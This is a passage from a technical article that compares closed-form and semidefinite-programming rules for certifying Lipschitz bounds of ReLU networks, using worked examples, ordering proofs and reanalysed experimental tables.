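With a fixed constant, SN takes as much computation as ECLipsE-Fast, and Shift also needs one largest singular value per layer. Power iteration finds this value by repeatedly multiplying a matrix by a vector, and Syed and Hu observe that this does not require inverting $M_k$ explicitly. GC and GCS replace the singular value with sums, and were faster than ECLipsE-Fast in Syed and Hu's timings of networks with 80 to 160 neurons per layer. The speedup is limited because a direct implementation of any of these rules must still compute all of $\Gamma_k$, which the next recursion matrix contains, and that step accounts for the $m^3$ in the running time. Only the norm product avoids this step, since it uses no recursion and needs one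 largest singular value per weight matrix.

The rules and their multipliers for the example layer are as follows.

| Rule | Inverse multiplier of neuron $i$ | Range of $c$ | Multipliers for $\Gamma_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | $\prod_{m\le k}\sigma_{\max}^2(W_m)$ | none | (0.191, 0.191) |
| ECLipsE-Fast | $\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)$ | fixed at 1 | (0.191, 0.191) |
| SN | $\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)/c$ | 0 to 2 | $c\cdot$(0.191, 0.191) |
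| GC | $\sum_j\lvert\Gamma_k(i,j)\rvert/c$ | 0 to 2 | (0.167, 0.250) at $c=1$ |
| GCS | $\sum_jq_j\lvert\Gamma_k(i,j)\rvert/(c\,q_i)$ | 0 to 2 | (0.200, 0.167) at $c=1$ |
| Shift | $T_k(i,i)+c\,\sigma_{\max}(\tfrac12\Gamma_k-T_k)$ | above 1 | (0.270, 0.370) at $c=1.7$ |

All of these pairs are feasible, but some are closer to the limit than others. The product $(1/\lambda_1-2)(1/\lambda_2-1)$, which must exceed 1, is 13.7 for ECLipsE-Fast, 12 for GC, 15 for GCS and 2.9 for Shift. Being closer to the limit doesn't by itself make the bound tighter or looser, because the bound also depends on the next weight matrix, $W_2$, which none of the formulas for $\Lambda_1$ includes.

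## Why the bounds cannot be ranked before they are computed

The example layer from the previous section, with $W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, needs only output weights to become a complete network. With $W_2=(1,1)$ the network is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

The network's output is steepest where both neurons are active. There it equals $3x_1+x_2$, so the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.162. If the second output weight is changed to $-1$, the output is steepest where only the first neuron is active, and the constant is 2. With output weights $(2,1)$, the steepest piece is $5x_1+x_2$ and the constant is $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.099.

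None of the closed-form rules uses $W_2$ to choose $\Lambda_1$, so each rule gives the same multipliers and the same recursion matrix $M_2$ in all three networks. Only the last step, $\sqrt{W_2M_2^{-1}W_2^{\mathsf T}}$, differs between networks. The values in the table come from a hand calculation, not a published experiment. The sweep constants are 1 for GC and GCS, 1.7 for Shift, and 1.3 for SN. Syed and Hu also used 1.3 for SN on their MNIST networks.

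| | $W_2=(1,1)$ | $W_2=(1,-1)$ | $W_2=(2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | 3.162 | 2.000 | 5.099 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 3.162 | 2.000 | 5.099 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 3.196 | 2.090 | 5.107 |
| Norm product | 3.236 | 3.236 | 5.117 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.196 | 2.430 | 5.107 |
| SN | 3.337 | 2.196 | 5.350 |
| GC | 3.162 | 2.374 | 5.187 |
| GCS | 3.235 | 2.486 | 5.099 |
| Shift | 3.837 | 2.037 | 6.203 |

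Among the closed-form rules, GC gives the tightest bound on the first network, Shift on the second, and GCS on the third. A single sign change in the network changes Shift from the loosest bound to the tightest. GC equals the true Lipschitz constant on the first network but is looser than the norm product on the third.

The reversal for Shift comes from the off-diagonal entries of $M_2^{-1}$. For output weights $(1,\pm1)$, the squared bound is the sum of the two diagonal entries plus or minus twice the off-diagonal entry. This is $8.06\pm2.16$ for ECLipsE-Fast and $9.44\pm5.29$ for Shift. The ellipsoid that $M_2$ defines for Shift is long in the direction where both activations change together and short in the direction where they change oppositely. Shift therefore gives a larger bound than ECLipsE-Fast when the output adds the activations and a smaller one when it subtracts them.

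### When one recursion matrix is better than another

Suppose two sets of multipliers for the first $k$ layers lead to recursion matrices $M_{k+1}$ and $M'_{k+1}$ with $M_{k+1}\succeq M'_{k+1}$, meaning that the difference has no negative eigenvalue. Then the first set is at least as good, whatever the later weights are. Inverting positive definite matrices reverses their order, so the layer matrices satisfy $\Gamma_{k+1}\preceq\Gamma'_{k+1}$. If both cases use the same $\Lambda_{k+1}$, then

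$$M_{k+2}=2\Lambda_{k+1}-\Lambda_{k+1}\Gamma_{k+1}\Lambda_{k+1}\ \succeq\ 2\Lambda_{k+1}-\Lambda_{k+1}\Gamma'_{k+1}\Lambda_{k+1}=M'_{k+2},$$

and the argument repeats up to the output. Any later multipliers that are feasible in the second case are also feasible in the first, and they give a bound that is no larger. Geometrically, the first ellipsoid lies inside the second.

Two ellipsoids can also cross, with each one longer in some direction. The matrices are then ordered neither way. In the example, the difference between the recursion matrices of ECLipsE-Fast and GC is

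$$\begin{pmatrix}0.236&-0.073\\-0.073&0.309\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.222&-0.083\\-0.083&0.375\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.014&0.010\\0.010&-0.066\end{pmatrix},$$

which has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The same is true of all ten pairs among ECLipsE-Fast, SN, GC, GCS and Shift with these constants. Wherever two recursion matrices are unordered, some output weights favour the first and others favour the second. GC beats ECLipsE-Fast for $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, for instance, and loses to it for $(2,1)$.

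Xu and Sivaranjani rely on a weaker version of this argument to justify working layer by layer. Their lemma compares a layer matrix with a scaled-down copy of itself, which is always smaller. They then measure the size of a layer matrix by its largest singular value. But layer matrices from different multipliers usually differ in shape as well as size, and the one whose largest singular value is smaller need not be smaller in the matrix order. Xu and Sivaranjani acknowledge that the shape can vary and call the resulting loss "unavoidable but minor".

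For the same reason, a tighter bound on the first part of a network does not guarantee a tighter bound on the whole. With the two activations of the example layer as the output, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of 2.288 and Shift gives 2.780, but Shift gives the smaller bound after the output weights $(1,-1)$ are applied. The same problem arises in Wang and colleagues' stability test, which takes a certificate for all but the last layer and uses its recursion matrix in a second matrix inequality. A smaller bound on the early layers guarantees a larger minimum eigenvalue for that matrix, but they claim only that this can "potentially" make the test less conservative.

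When a closed-form rule sets the later multipliers, a better layer matrix can lead to a looser bound, because the rule recomputes the multipliers from the new matrix. One example is SN with $c=1.5$ when the layer matrix is either $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, which is better, or $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$. SN sets both multipliers to 1.5 in the first case and to 0.75 in the second, which makes the first neuron's entry in the next recursion matrix 0.75 and 0.94, respectively. If the output depends only on that neuron, with weight 1, the bound is 1.15 for the better matrix and 1.03 for the other. The proof at the end of this section implies that this cannot happen with ECLipsE-Fast.

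### Larger multipliers are not better multipliers

Since larger recursion matrices help, it would be convenient if larger multipliers produced them. For a layer with a single neuron, $M_{k+1}=2\lambda-g\lambda^2$, where $g$ is the only entry of $\Gamma_k$, and this peaks at $\lambda=1/g$, which is SN with $c=1$. For a wider layer, completing the square gives the corresponding formula when $\Gamma_k$ has an inverse:

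$$M_{k+1}=\Gamma_k^{-1}-(\Lambda_k-\Gamma_k^{-1})\,\Gamma_k\,(\Lambda_k-\Gamma_k^{-1}).$$

The subtracted term has no negative eigenvalues, so $\Gamma_k^{-1}$ is an upper bound on the recursion matrix $M_{k+1}$. The two are equal only if $\Lambda_k=\Gamma_k^{-1}$. Since $\Lambda_k$ must be diagonal, this is possible only when $\Gamma_k$ is diagonal too.

The best multipliers are therefore clear only when the layer matrix is diagonal, in which case those of GC and GCS with $c=1$ are best for that layer whatever comes after it. For any other layer matrix, each choice of multipliers comes close to the ceiling in some directions and stays well below it in others.

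We therefore cannot rank the bounds by comparing the rules' multipliers. In the example, Shift has the largest multipliers for both neurons, 0.270 and 0.370, but gives the loosest bound for $(1,1)$ and the tightest for $(1,-1)$.

### The best multipliers depend on later weights

For some networks it is possible to write down the best multipliers, and the formula contains the next layer's weights. Consider the last hidden layer of a network with one output, and write $w$ for the column of output weights. Suppose that these weights are all positive and that the layer matrix $\Gamma$ has no negative entries. If each neuron has some incoming weight, the best choice is

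$$\Lambda(i,i)=\frac{w_i}{(\Gamma w)_i}.$$

These multipliers satisfy $\Lambda^{-1}w=\Gamma w$. Substituting this into $M=2\Lambda-\Lambda\Gamma\Lambda$ gives $M\Lambda^{-1}w=w$, so $M^{-1}w=\Gamma w$ and the squared bound is $w^{\mathsf T}\Gamma w$. The ceiling on $M$ implies $M^{-1}\succeq\Gamma$ for all feasible multipliers, so none gives a smaller bound.

This explains two of the exact results in the table. For $w=(1,1)$ the formula gives $1/6$ and $1/4$, which are GC's multipliers, because multiplying $\Gamma$ by a vector of ones produces its row sums. For $w=(2,1)$ it gives $1/5$ and $1/6$, which are GCS's multipliers, because the scale GCS used, the diagonal $(4,2)$ of $\Gamma_1$, happens to be proportional to the output weights. GC is in effect tuned to an output that adds all neurons equally, and GCS to one that weights them by its scale. The formula can fail when the output weights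 have mixed signs. For $(1,-1)$ the best multipliers are $1/4$ and $1/2$, and of the rules, Shift comes closest to these.

A general result follows from the same algebra: unless $\Gamma_k$ is diagonal, no multipliers for layer $k$ are best for all possible later weights. If some $\Lambda_k$ were, it would have to maximise $v^{\mathsf T}M_{k+1}v$ for every vector $v$. Setting the derivative with respect to the $i$-th multiplier to zero gives

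$$v_i\big(v_i-(\Gamma_k\Lambda_kv)_i\big)=0\quad\text{for every } v \text{ and every } i .$$

This forces $\Gamma_k\Lambda_k=I$, so $\Gamma_k$ must be diagonal. Therefore, if a formula leaves out the later weights and the layer matrix is not diagonal, other multipliers would give a smaller bound for some output weights.

Syed and Hu prove that every rule gives a valid bound, but they only assert that the bounds are incomparable. They write that the feasible points are in general "not directly comparable", that it is hard to tell beforehand which will be tightest, and that the answer depends on the structure of the network and on the input domain. The input domain cannot affect the bounds as they define them, because none of their formulas contains it. To support their claim of incomparability, they observe that the best $\Lambda_l$ for the last hidden layer depends on $W_{l+1}$, and that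 the best choices for earlier layers depend on one another in a way that is hard to untangle. They also report experiments in which Shift gave the smallest bounds on trained MNIST networks and GC on random ones. The two-neuron example and the derivative argument prove that the bounds are incomparable.

### What ECLipsE-Fast optimises

Xu and Sivaranjani showed that ECLipsE-Fast minimises $\sigma_{\max}(M_{k+1}^{-1})$ among equal multipliers. The ceiling on $M_{k+1}$ extends this result to all feasible multipliers. Since $M_{k+1}^{-1}\succeq\Gamma_k$, none of them can bring this quantity below $\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)$, and ECLipsE-Fast attains that value. For a given $M_k$, it is therefore the best choice against the worst possible next weight matrix of a given size. In the example, when the output weights have length 1, ECLipsE-Fast's bound never exceeds 2.288, while Shift's can reach 2.780.

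However, a network's actual next weight matrix may be far from the worst one, as with the pair $(1,-1)$. Xu and Sivaranjani say that a smaller $\sigma_{\max}(M_{k+1}^{-1})$ leads "roughly speaking" to a smaller layer matrix at the next step. Syed and Hu object that it has no direct relationship to the final bound, $\sigma_{\max}(W_{l+1}M_{l+1}^{-1}W_{l+1}^{\mathsf T})$. They are right that it does not determine how the bounds rank, but the objection is slightly overstated, because the final squared bound cannot exceed $\sigma_{\max}(M_{l+1}^{-1})$ times $\sigma_{\max}^2(W_{l+1})$. Minimising the first factor lowers this upper limit, but the bound itself can lie anywhere below it.

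The slower ECLipsE does take $W_{k+1}$ into account when it chooses $\Lambda_k$. With one hidden layer this is the same problem as LipSDP-Neuron. In deeper networks ECLipsE still minimises the largest singular value of the next layer matrix and not the final bound, so the matrix-order argument doesn't guarantee that it beats ECLipsE-Fast. In practice looking one layer ahead seems to recover nearly everything, at least on random networks. Xu and Sivaranjani report these bounds for a network with 50 layers of 20 neurons:

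| Method | Certified bound |
|---|---|
| Norm product | 49.70 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 30.88 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 30.76 |
| ECLipsE | 18.97 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 18.85 |

Here ECLipsE-Fast is within half a percent of the best bound provable when every neuron in a layer has the same multiplier. That restriction causes most of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and LipSDP-Neuron, and no choice of sweep constants in SN could remove that part of the gap.

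### The same function can have a different order

The ranking can differ between two networks that compute the same function. ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(az)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every positive $a$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $a$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $a$ leaves the function unchanged. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* shows that such rescaling can make the norm product arbitrarily large. The rescaling also affects LipSDP-Layer, but not LipSDP-Neuron, which has a separate multiplier for each neuron that can compensate for it.

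Rescaling can also reverse the order of two closed-form rules. In the example with output weights $(1,1)$, suppose the first neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.816, and its output weight is divided by the same factor, giving 1.225. The function and its Lipschitz constant of 3.162 stay the same, but the bounds change.

| | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
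| Norm product | 3.236 | 3.162 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.196 | 3.162 |
| GC | 3.162 | 3.168 |

Before the rescaling, GC was exact and ECLipsE-Fast was not. After it, ECLipsE-Fast and the norm product are both exact. The factor $\sqrt{2/3}$ makes the output weights an eigenvector of the layer matrix, so the best multipliers in the formula above are equal.

The effect also occurs in larger examples. The same paper reports a norm product of 26.78 for a three-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, with 100 neurons per layer. A numerical search for better scalings reduced it to 21.94, while ECLipsE gave 17.88. Rescaling alone closed a little over half of the gap between the norm product and the ECLipsE bound.

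### Rankings that hold for every network

Some comparisons can be settled in advance.

The bound from LipSDP-Neuron, the program of Fazlyab and colleagues, is never looser than the bound from any closed-form rule, because the program minimises over a feasible set that includes a point supplied by each rule.

LipSDP-Layer is never worse than SN because SN uses equal multipliers. An equal multiplier satisfies its layer's feasibility condition exactly when it has SN's form with a constant between 0 and 2. SN would therefore match LipSDP-Layer if one could find the best constant for each layer separately, but it can fall short when all layers share one constant.

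ECLipsE-Fast is SN with $c=1$, so SN with the best $c$ from a search that includes 1 never gives a larger bound than ECLipsE-Fast.

**ECLipsE-Fast is never worse than SN with constants of at most 1 in every layer.** Let $M_k$ be the recursion matrix of ECLipsE-Fast and $M'_k$ that of SN with such constants, and suppose that $M_k\succeq M'_k$. Both start from the identity, so this holds at the first layer. Then $\Gamma_k\preceq\Gamma'_k$, and ECLipsE-Fast's multiplier is at least as large as SN's:

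$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)}\ \ge\ \frac{c_k}{\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma'_k)} .$$

For an eigenvalue $g$ of $\Gamma_k$, the corresponding eigenvalue of $M_{k+1}$ is $2\lambda-g\lambda^2$, which rises with $\lambda$ up to $1/g$. Since $1/\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)$ is no larger than any $1/g$, moving from SN's multiplier to ECLipsE-Fast's raises every eigenvalue or leaves it unchanged. The smaller layer matrix also helps, so $M_{k+1}\succeq M'_{k+1}$, and the same argument applies at each later layer up to the output.

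**ECLipsE-Fast is never worse than the norm product.** The norm product's multipliers have SN's form with constants of at most 1, so the previous proof covers them, and the norm-product formula is never smaller than the bound those multipliers support. Syed and Hu describe the advantage of ECLipsE-Fast over the norm product as an experimental observation, but only the size of the advantage has to be found by experiment.

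Together these results give a chain:

$$\text{LipSDP-Neuron}\le\text{LipSDP-Layer}\le\text{SN (best } c)\le\text{ECLipsE-Fast}\le\text{norm product}.$$

SN belongs in the chain only when its best constant is used. With a fixed constant above 1, it can give a looser bound than the norm product. In the example with output weights $(1,1)$, SN gives 3.337 and the norm product gives 3.236.

The only guarantee about GC, GCS and Shift relative to this chain is that none of them can be tighter than LipSDP-Neuron. They can be tighter than LipSDP-Layer because they use a separate multiplier for each neuron, and in the example each is tighter on one of the three networks: GC with 3.162 against 3.196, GCS with 5.099 against 5.107, and Shift with 2.037 against 2.090. GC and Shift are also looser than the norm product on at least one network. Including ECLipsE-Fast among the computed bounds therefore guarantees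 that the smallest is no larger than the norm product.

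## How weights, depth and width change the order

GC, GCS and Shift have no fixed place in that chain, so experiments are needed to find where they usually fall on realistic networks. The main evidence is Syed and Hu's comparison, in which Shift was tightest on trained networks and GC was tightest on random ones.

### Trained networks

The four trained networks, taken from Xu and Sivaranjani, classify handwritten digits. Each takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, has two hidden layers of equal width and ten outputs, and classifies at least 97 percent of test images correctly. In this section the output layer counts as a layer, as in both papers' experiments, so these networks have three layers. Syed and Hu set the sweep constant to 1.3 for SN, 1.99 for GC and GCS, and 1.7 for Shift.

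| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE-Fast | SN | GC | GCS | Shift | Shift's gain over ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.79 | 17.40 | 18.23 | 17.71 | 17.32 | 7.8% |
| 200 | 19.66 | 19.29 | 20.58 | 19.28 | 19.04 | 3.2% |
| 300 | 19.50 | 18.75 | 20.82 | 19.20 | 18.44 | 5.4% |
| 400 | 19.92 | 19.04 | 21.38 | 19.92 | 18.92 | 5.0% |

Shift's lead over SN is small, between 0.5 and 1.7 percent. Most of the gain over ECLipsE-Fast therefore comes from larger multipliers, which SN also has, and not from Shift's special treatment of the diagonal. A short calculation shows how close the two rules are. If the diagonal entries of the layer matrix $\Gamma_k$ all equal $d$, and its largest eigenvalue $\sigma$ is more than twice $d$, Shift with constant $c$ gives exactly SN's multipliers with constant

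$$\frac{2}{c-(c-1)\,d/\sigma}.$$

For $c=1.7$, this lies between 1.18 and 1.31 when $d/\sigma$ is between 0 and 1/4, so Shift at 1.7 and SN at 1.3 are nearly the same rule on a layer whose neurons are about equally sensitive to the input.

GC falls behind ECLipsE-Fast as the networks get wider. Its bound is 3 percent tighter at 100 neurons, but 4.7, 6.8 and 7.3 percent looser at 200, 300 and 400.

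### Random networks

For the second experiment, Syed and Hu used Xu and Sivaranjani's code to generate random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output. They set the constants to 1 for SN, GC and GCS and to 2 for Shift. With a constant of 1, SN is ECLipsE-Fast by definition, so the two share a column in the table below, which covers networks with 100 neurons per layer.

| Layers | Norm product | ECLipsE-Fast and SN | GC | GCS | Shift | ECLipsE | GC's gain over ECLipsE-Fast |
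|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.346 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.276 | about 3% |
| 30 | 2.521 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 1.904 | about 4% |
| 50 | 46.466 | 39.53 | 37.43 | 44.50 | 39.48 | 33.261 | 5.3% |
| 75 | 6.933 | 5.63 | 5.21 | 6.62 | 5.62 | 4.524 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 95.263 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 91.33 | 74.40 | 57.734 | 9.3% |

The norm products and the bounds from the slower ECLipsE come from Xu and Sivaranjani. Their ECLipsE-Fast bounds match Syed and Hu's to every printed digit, so the networks are almost certainly the same. The code rescales each weight matrix to a norm drawn at random between 0.4 and 1.8, so the bounds do not rise steadily with depth, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

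GC is the tightest closed-form rule at every depth, and GCS is the loosest. GC closes about 30 percent of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE at 30 layers and about 40 percent at 100. Shift is almost indistinguishable from ECLipsE-Fast because, with $c=2$ and a diagonal that is small compared with $\sigma$, the formula above gives it an equivalent SN constant of almost exactly 1.

At 100 layers, Syed and Hu also varied the width.

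| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE-Fast and SN | GC | GCS | Shift | GC's gain over ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.05 | 0.04 | roughly 12% |
| 100 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 91.33 | 74.45 | 9.3% |
| 120 | 15.30 | 14.01 | 18.35 | 15.28 | 8.4% |
| 140 | 27.84 | 25.72 | 32.64 | 27.80 | 7.6% |
| 160 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | too few digits |

GC's advantage grows with depth and shrinks with width. The gain at 80 neurons uses the more precise ECLipsE-Fast bound of 0.041 from the earlier paper. The two tables give slightly different values for Shift on the network that appears in both.

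No choice of constants could have made SN competitive on these networks. SN uses equal multipliers within each layer, and no such rule can give a lower bound than LipSDP-Layer. At 30 layers, LipSDP-Layer gives 2.197, and ECLipsE-Fast is already at 2.204. GC can reach 2.11 only because it gives each neuron its own multiplier. On the trained network with 100 neurons, however, SN's bound was 7.4 percent lower than ECLipsE-Fast's, so LipSDP-Layer's must be at least 7.4 percent lower there too.

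All the shallow networks in these tables are trained, and all the deep ones are random. The two groups also differ in their numbers of inputs and outputs, and GC ran with a constant of 1.99 in one experiment and 1 in the other. The tables therefore don't establish that Shift suits shallow networks and GC suits deep ones. Each row describes a single network, so the tables also don't show how much the order varies between networks of the same size. Syed and Hu warn against reading the results as advice to use GC on every deep network.

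### The ratio to the norm product

Xu and Sivaranjani tested 40 random networks with 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer. Dividing the ECLipsE-Fast bound by the norm product removes the effect of the random rescaling, so the networks can be compared.

| Neurons per layer | 2 layers | 5 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.62 | too few digits |
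| 40 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The ratio falls with depth and rises with width. In further tests with 50 layers, it rose from 0.88 at 200 neurons to 0.91 at 1,000. ECLipsE's ratio follows the same pattern but is lower. With 80 neurons, it falls from 0.77 at 20 layers to 0.56 at 100.

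For large networks, Xu and Sivaranjani also ran LipSDP on pieces of the network and multiplied the resulting bounds. With 50 layers of 150 neurons, split into five-layer pieces, LipSDP-Layer gave a ratio of 0.873, slightly worse than ECLipsE-Fast's 0.868. LipSDP-Layer's bound is never looser than ECLipsE-Fast's when it is computed on the whole network, but it can be looser when the network is split.

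The comparison also included CPLip, which Combettes and Pesquet published in 2020. Xu and Sivaranjani report that it gives the tightest bounds on small networks. Its running time rises steeply with depth, from 0.1 seconds at 10 layers to 159 seconds at 20 for networks with 20 neurons per layer, and it did not finish within 15 minutes on any deeper network tested.

The claim about tightness probably rests on a missing factor of 2. CPLip treats each activation as the average of the identity and another 1-Lipschitz function. For ReLU this is the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12(z+|z|)$. With one hidden layer the resulting bound is

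$$\tfrac12\big(\sigma_{\max}(W_2W_1)+\sigma_{\max}(W_2)\,\sigma_{\max}(W_1)\big),$$

which is at least half the norm product. For the two-layer network with 20 neurons, half the norm product is 0.510, but the published CPLip figure is 0.469. Doubling it gives 0.938, exactly the LipSDP-Layer bound for that network. On the other networks that CPLip could handle, the doubled figures also match LipSDP-Layer to within rounding or a fraction of a percent. If the factor is indeed missing, ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron are both tighter than CPLip, at 0.856 on this network.

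### Row sums and the signs of the weights

GC divides by the row sums of $|\Gamma_k|$, and ECLipsE-Fast divides by its largest eigenvalue. How these quantities compare depends heavily on whether the weights have mixed signs. The following argument is a derivation, not a published result.

Take a square weight matrix of width $n$ whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance $1/n$. The diagonal entries of $\Gamma=WW^{\mathsf T}$ are close to 1. Each off-diagonal entry has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$ and a random sign. The signs matter for the eigenvalues, and the largest one stays near 4 however wide the layer is. They do not matter for the row sums of absolute values, which grow as

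$$1+\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}} .$$

Every row has roughly the same sum, about 9 at $n=100$ and 17 at $n=400$, so GC acts like SN with its constant multiplied by 4 and divided by that sum. GC's constant must stay below 2, so the equivalent SN constant is below 1 from about 77 neurons on. SN with a constant below 1 is never tighter than ECLipsE-Fast.

The trained networks show the trend this account predicts, but the effect is much smaller. The GC bound becomes looser than the ECLipsE-Fast bound between 100 and 200 neurons. At 400 neurons, independent zero-mean weights would make the GC bound nearly twice the ECLipsE-Fast bound, but the measured GC bound is only 7 percent larger. Training evidently leaves the weights far from independent. A few strong directions in a weight matrix would raise the largest eigenvalue relative to the row sums and so narrow the difference.

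The comparison changes if no weight is negative. Then $\Gamma_1$ has no negative entries, and the off-diagonal entries of $M_2=2\Lambda_1-\Lambda_1\Gamma_1\Lambda_1$ are zero or negative. By a standard theorem, a positive definite matrix of this kind has an inverse with no negative entries. So $\Gamma_2=W_2M_2^{-1}W_2^{\mathsf T}$ has no negative entries either, and the same holds for every later layer. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix with no negative entries lies between its smallest and largest row sums. Row sums then track the eigenvalue at any width, and GC has no systematic disadvantage.

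### What kind of random weights GC won on

Whether GC's success on random networks fits this account depends on how the code drew the weights. Xu and Sivaranjani write that the weights follow a normal distribution but do not state its mean. Their published bounds are strong evidence that it was not zero.

With zero-mean weights, the direction that one layer stretches most is a random direction for the next layer, so the ECLipsE-Fast bound should get tighter relative to the norm product with every layer. In a random-matrix calculation for wide square layers, the ratio of the ECLipsE-Fast bound to the norm product falls by about 22 percent per layer. The ratio would be around 0.01 after 20 layers, but the published ratio at 100 neurons is 0.90.

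A positive mean explains the figures well. A matrix whose entries share a positive mean stretches most the direction in which all coordinates are equal, apart from chance variation in its row and column sums. Consecutive layers then nearly line up, and the norm product is nearly exact. Write $r$ for the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean, $n$ for the width and $N$ for the number of layers. With four inputs and one output, multiplying the overlaps between consecutive layers gives

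$$\frac{L}{\text{norm product}}\ \approx\ \frac{2}{\sqrt{(1+r)(4+r)}}\Big(1+\frac rn\Big)^{-(N-2)} .$$

Setting $r=1/3$ reproduces the published ratios of ECLipsE to the norm product.

| Network | Formula with $r=1/3$ | Published ECLipsE ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 to 100 neurons | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| 50 layers, 20 neurons | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 50 layers, 40 neurons | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 50 layers, 100 neurons | 0.71 | 0.72 |
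| 50 layers, 200 neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 layers, 80 neurons | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The formula is within about 10 percent, and usually much closer, for all 40 networks whose bounds are printed with enough digits to check. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have exactly $r=1/3$. A normal distribution with a mean of 1.7 standard deviations has the same ratio and would fit equally well. Checking the code would show which distribution was used, but nearly all the weights were positive in either case.

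This also explains the order of the rules. When the layer matrix has no negative entries, each of the three rules with $c=1$ loses nothing in one direction $v$, meaning that $M_{k+1}^{-1}v=\Gamma_kv$. This direction is the top eigenvector of $\Gamma_k$ for ECLipsE-Fast, the all-ones vector for GC, and the diagonal of $\Gamma_k$ for GCS. The next weight matrix stretches roughly the all-ones direction, so GC's direction is nearly right. The eigenvector differs from the all-ones vector by the chance variation between neurons, and the diagonal exaggerates that variation because it contains squared sensitivities.

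By the same estimate, GC's bound is about $0.98\,e^{-(N-2)/(12n)}$ times ECLipsE-Fast's, so the gain should grow with depth and shrink with width. For 50, 75 and 100 layers of 100 neurons, the estimate predicts gains of 5.9, 7.8 and 9.7 percent, and Syed and Hu measured 5.3, 7.5 and 9.3. For 100 layers of 120 and 140 neurons, it predicts 8.5 and 7.6 percent, and they measured 8.4 and 7.6. GC therefore does well in these experiments because the weights share a sign, and there is no reason to expect the same on deep networks with mixed signs.

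For networks with only positive weights and one output, there is no need to choose a rule at all. Start from the output weights $w_l=W_{l+1}^{\mathsf T}$, work backwards with $w_{k-1}=W_k^{\mathsf T}w_k$, and give neuron $i$ of layer $k$ the multiplier $(w_k)_i/(\Gamma_kw_k)_i$. This extends the formula for the last hidden layer in the previous section. The same algebra as there shows that

$$w_k^{\mathsf T}M_{k+1}^{-1}w_k=w_k^{\mathsf T}\Gamma_kw_k=w_{k-1}^{\mathsf T}M_k^{-1}w_{k-1},$$

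and following the chain back to the input leaves a squared bound of $\|w_0\|^2$. So the bound is the norm of the product $W_{l+1}\cdots W_1$. For a ReLU network this is also the true Lipschitz constant, because a large enough positive input activates every neuron. LipSDP-Neuron is therefore exact on such networks, and multiplying the weight matrices together gives the same number without a solver.

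### Zero-mean networks

Random networks with zero-mean weights are more relevant to practice, because training usually starts from them. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determine how the true constant behaves there. They consider networks with $d$ inputs, one output, and $L$ hidden layers of equal width (here $L$ is a number of layers, not a Lipschitz constant). The weights are independent and normal, with a variance of $2/\text{width}$ in all layers but the last, a variant of the common He initialisation. Without biases and with sufficiently wide layers, the Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, within a constant factor of

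$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} .$$

Going from 1 hidden layer to 100 raises this expression by a factor of only 2.4. For very wide networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues cite an earlier upper bound of order $\sqrt{d\,\ln(\text{width})}$, which does not contain the depth. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) also allows random biases, but its upper bound for deep networks grows exponentially with depth.

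The certified bounds grow exponentially with depth on these networks. Each square weight matrix has a largest singular value of about 2.8, so the norm product grows by that factor with every layer. The random-matrix calculation above gives a factor of about 2.2 for ECLipsE-Fast. Going from 1 to 20 hidden layers therefore multiplies the norm product by about 400 million and the ECLipsE-Fast bound by about 3 million, while the true constant roughly doubles. ECLipsE-Fast improves on the norm product by far more here than in any of the published tables, but its bound is still too loose to be useful.

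The theorem requires a width of at least some multiple of $dL^6\ln(eL)$, which is about a billion neurons for 4 inputs and 20 hidden layers, so it does not formally cover networks of the size used in the experiments. Biases also weaken the result. Dirksen and colleagues prove that the lower bound holds for any biases, but their upper bound for typical random biases is of order $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt L+\sqrt{\ln(\text{width})})$. This grows faster with depth than the lower bound, though still far more slowly than any exponential.

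### When the norm product is nearly tight

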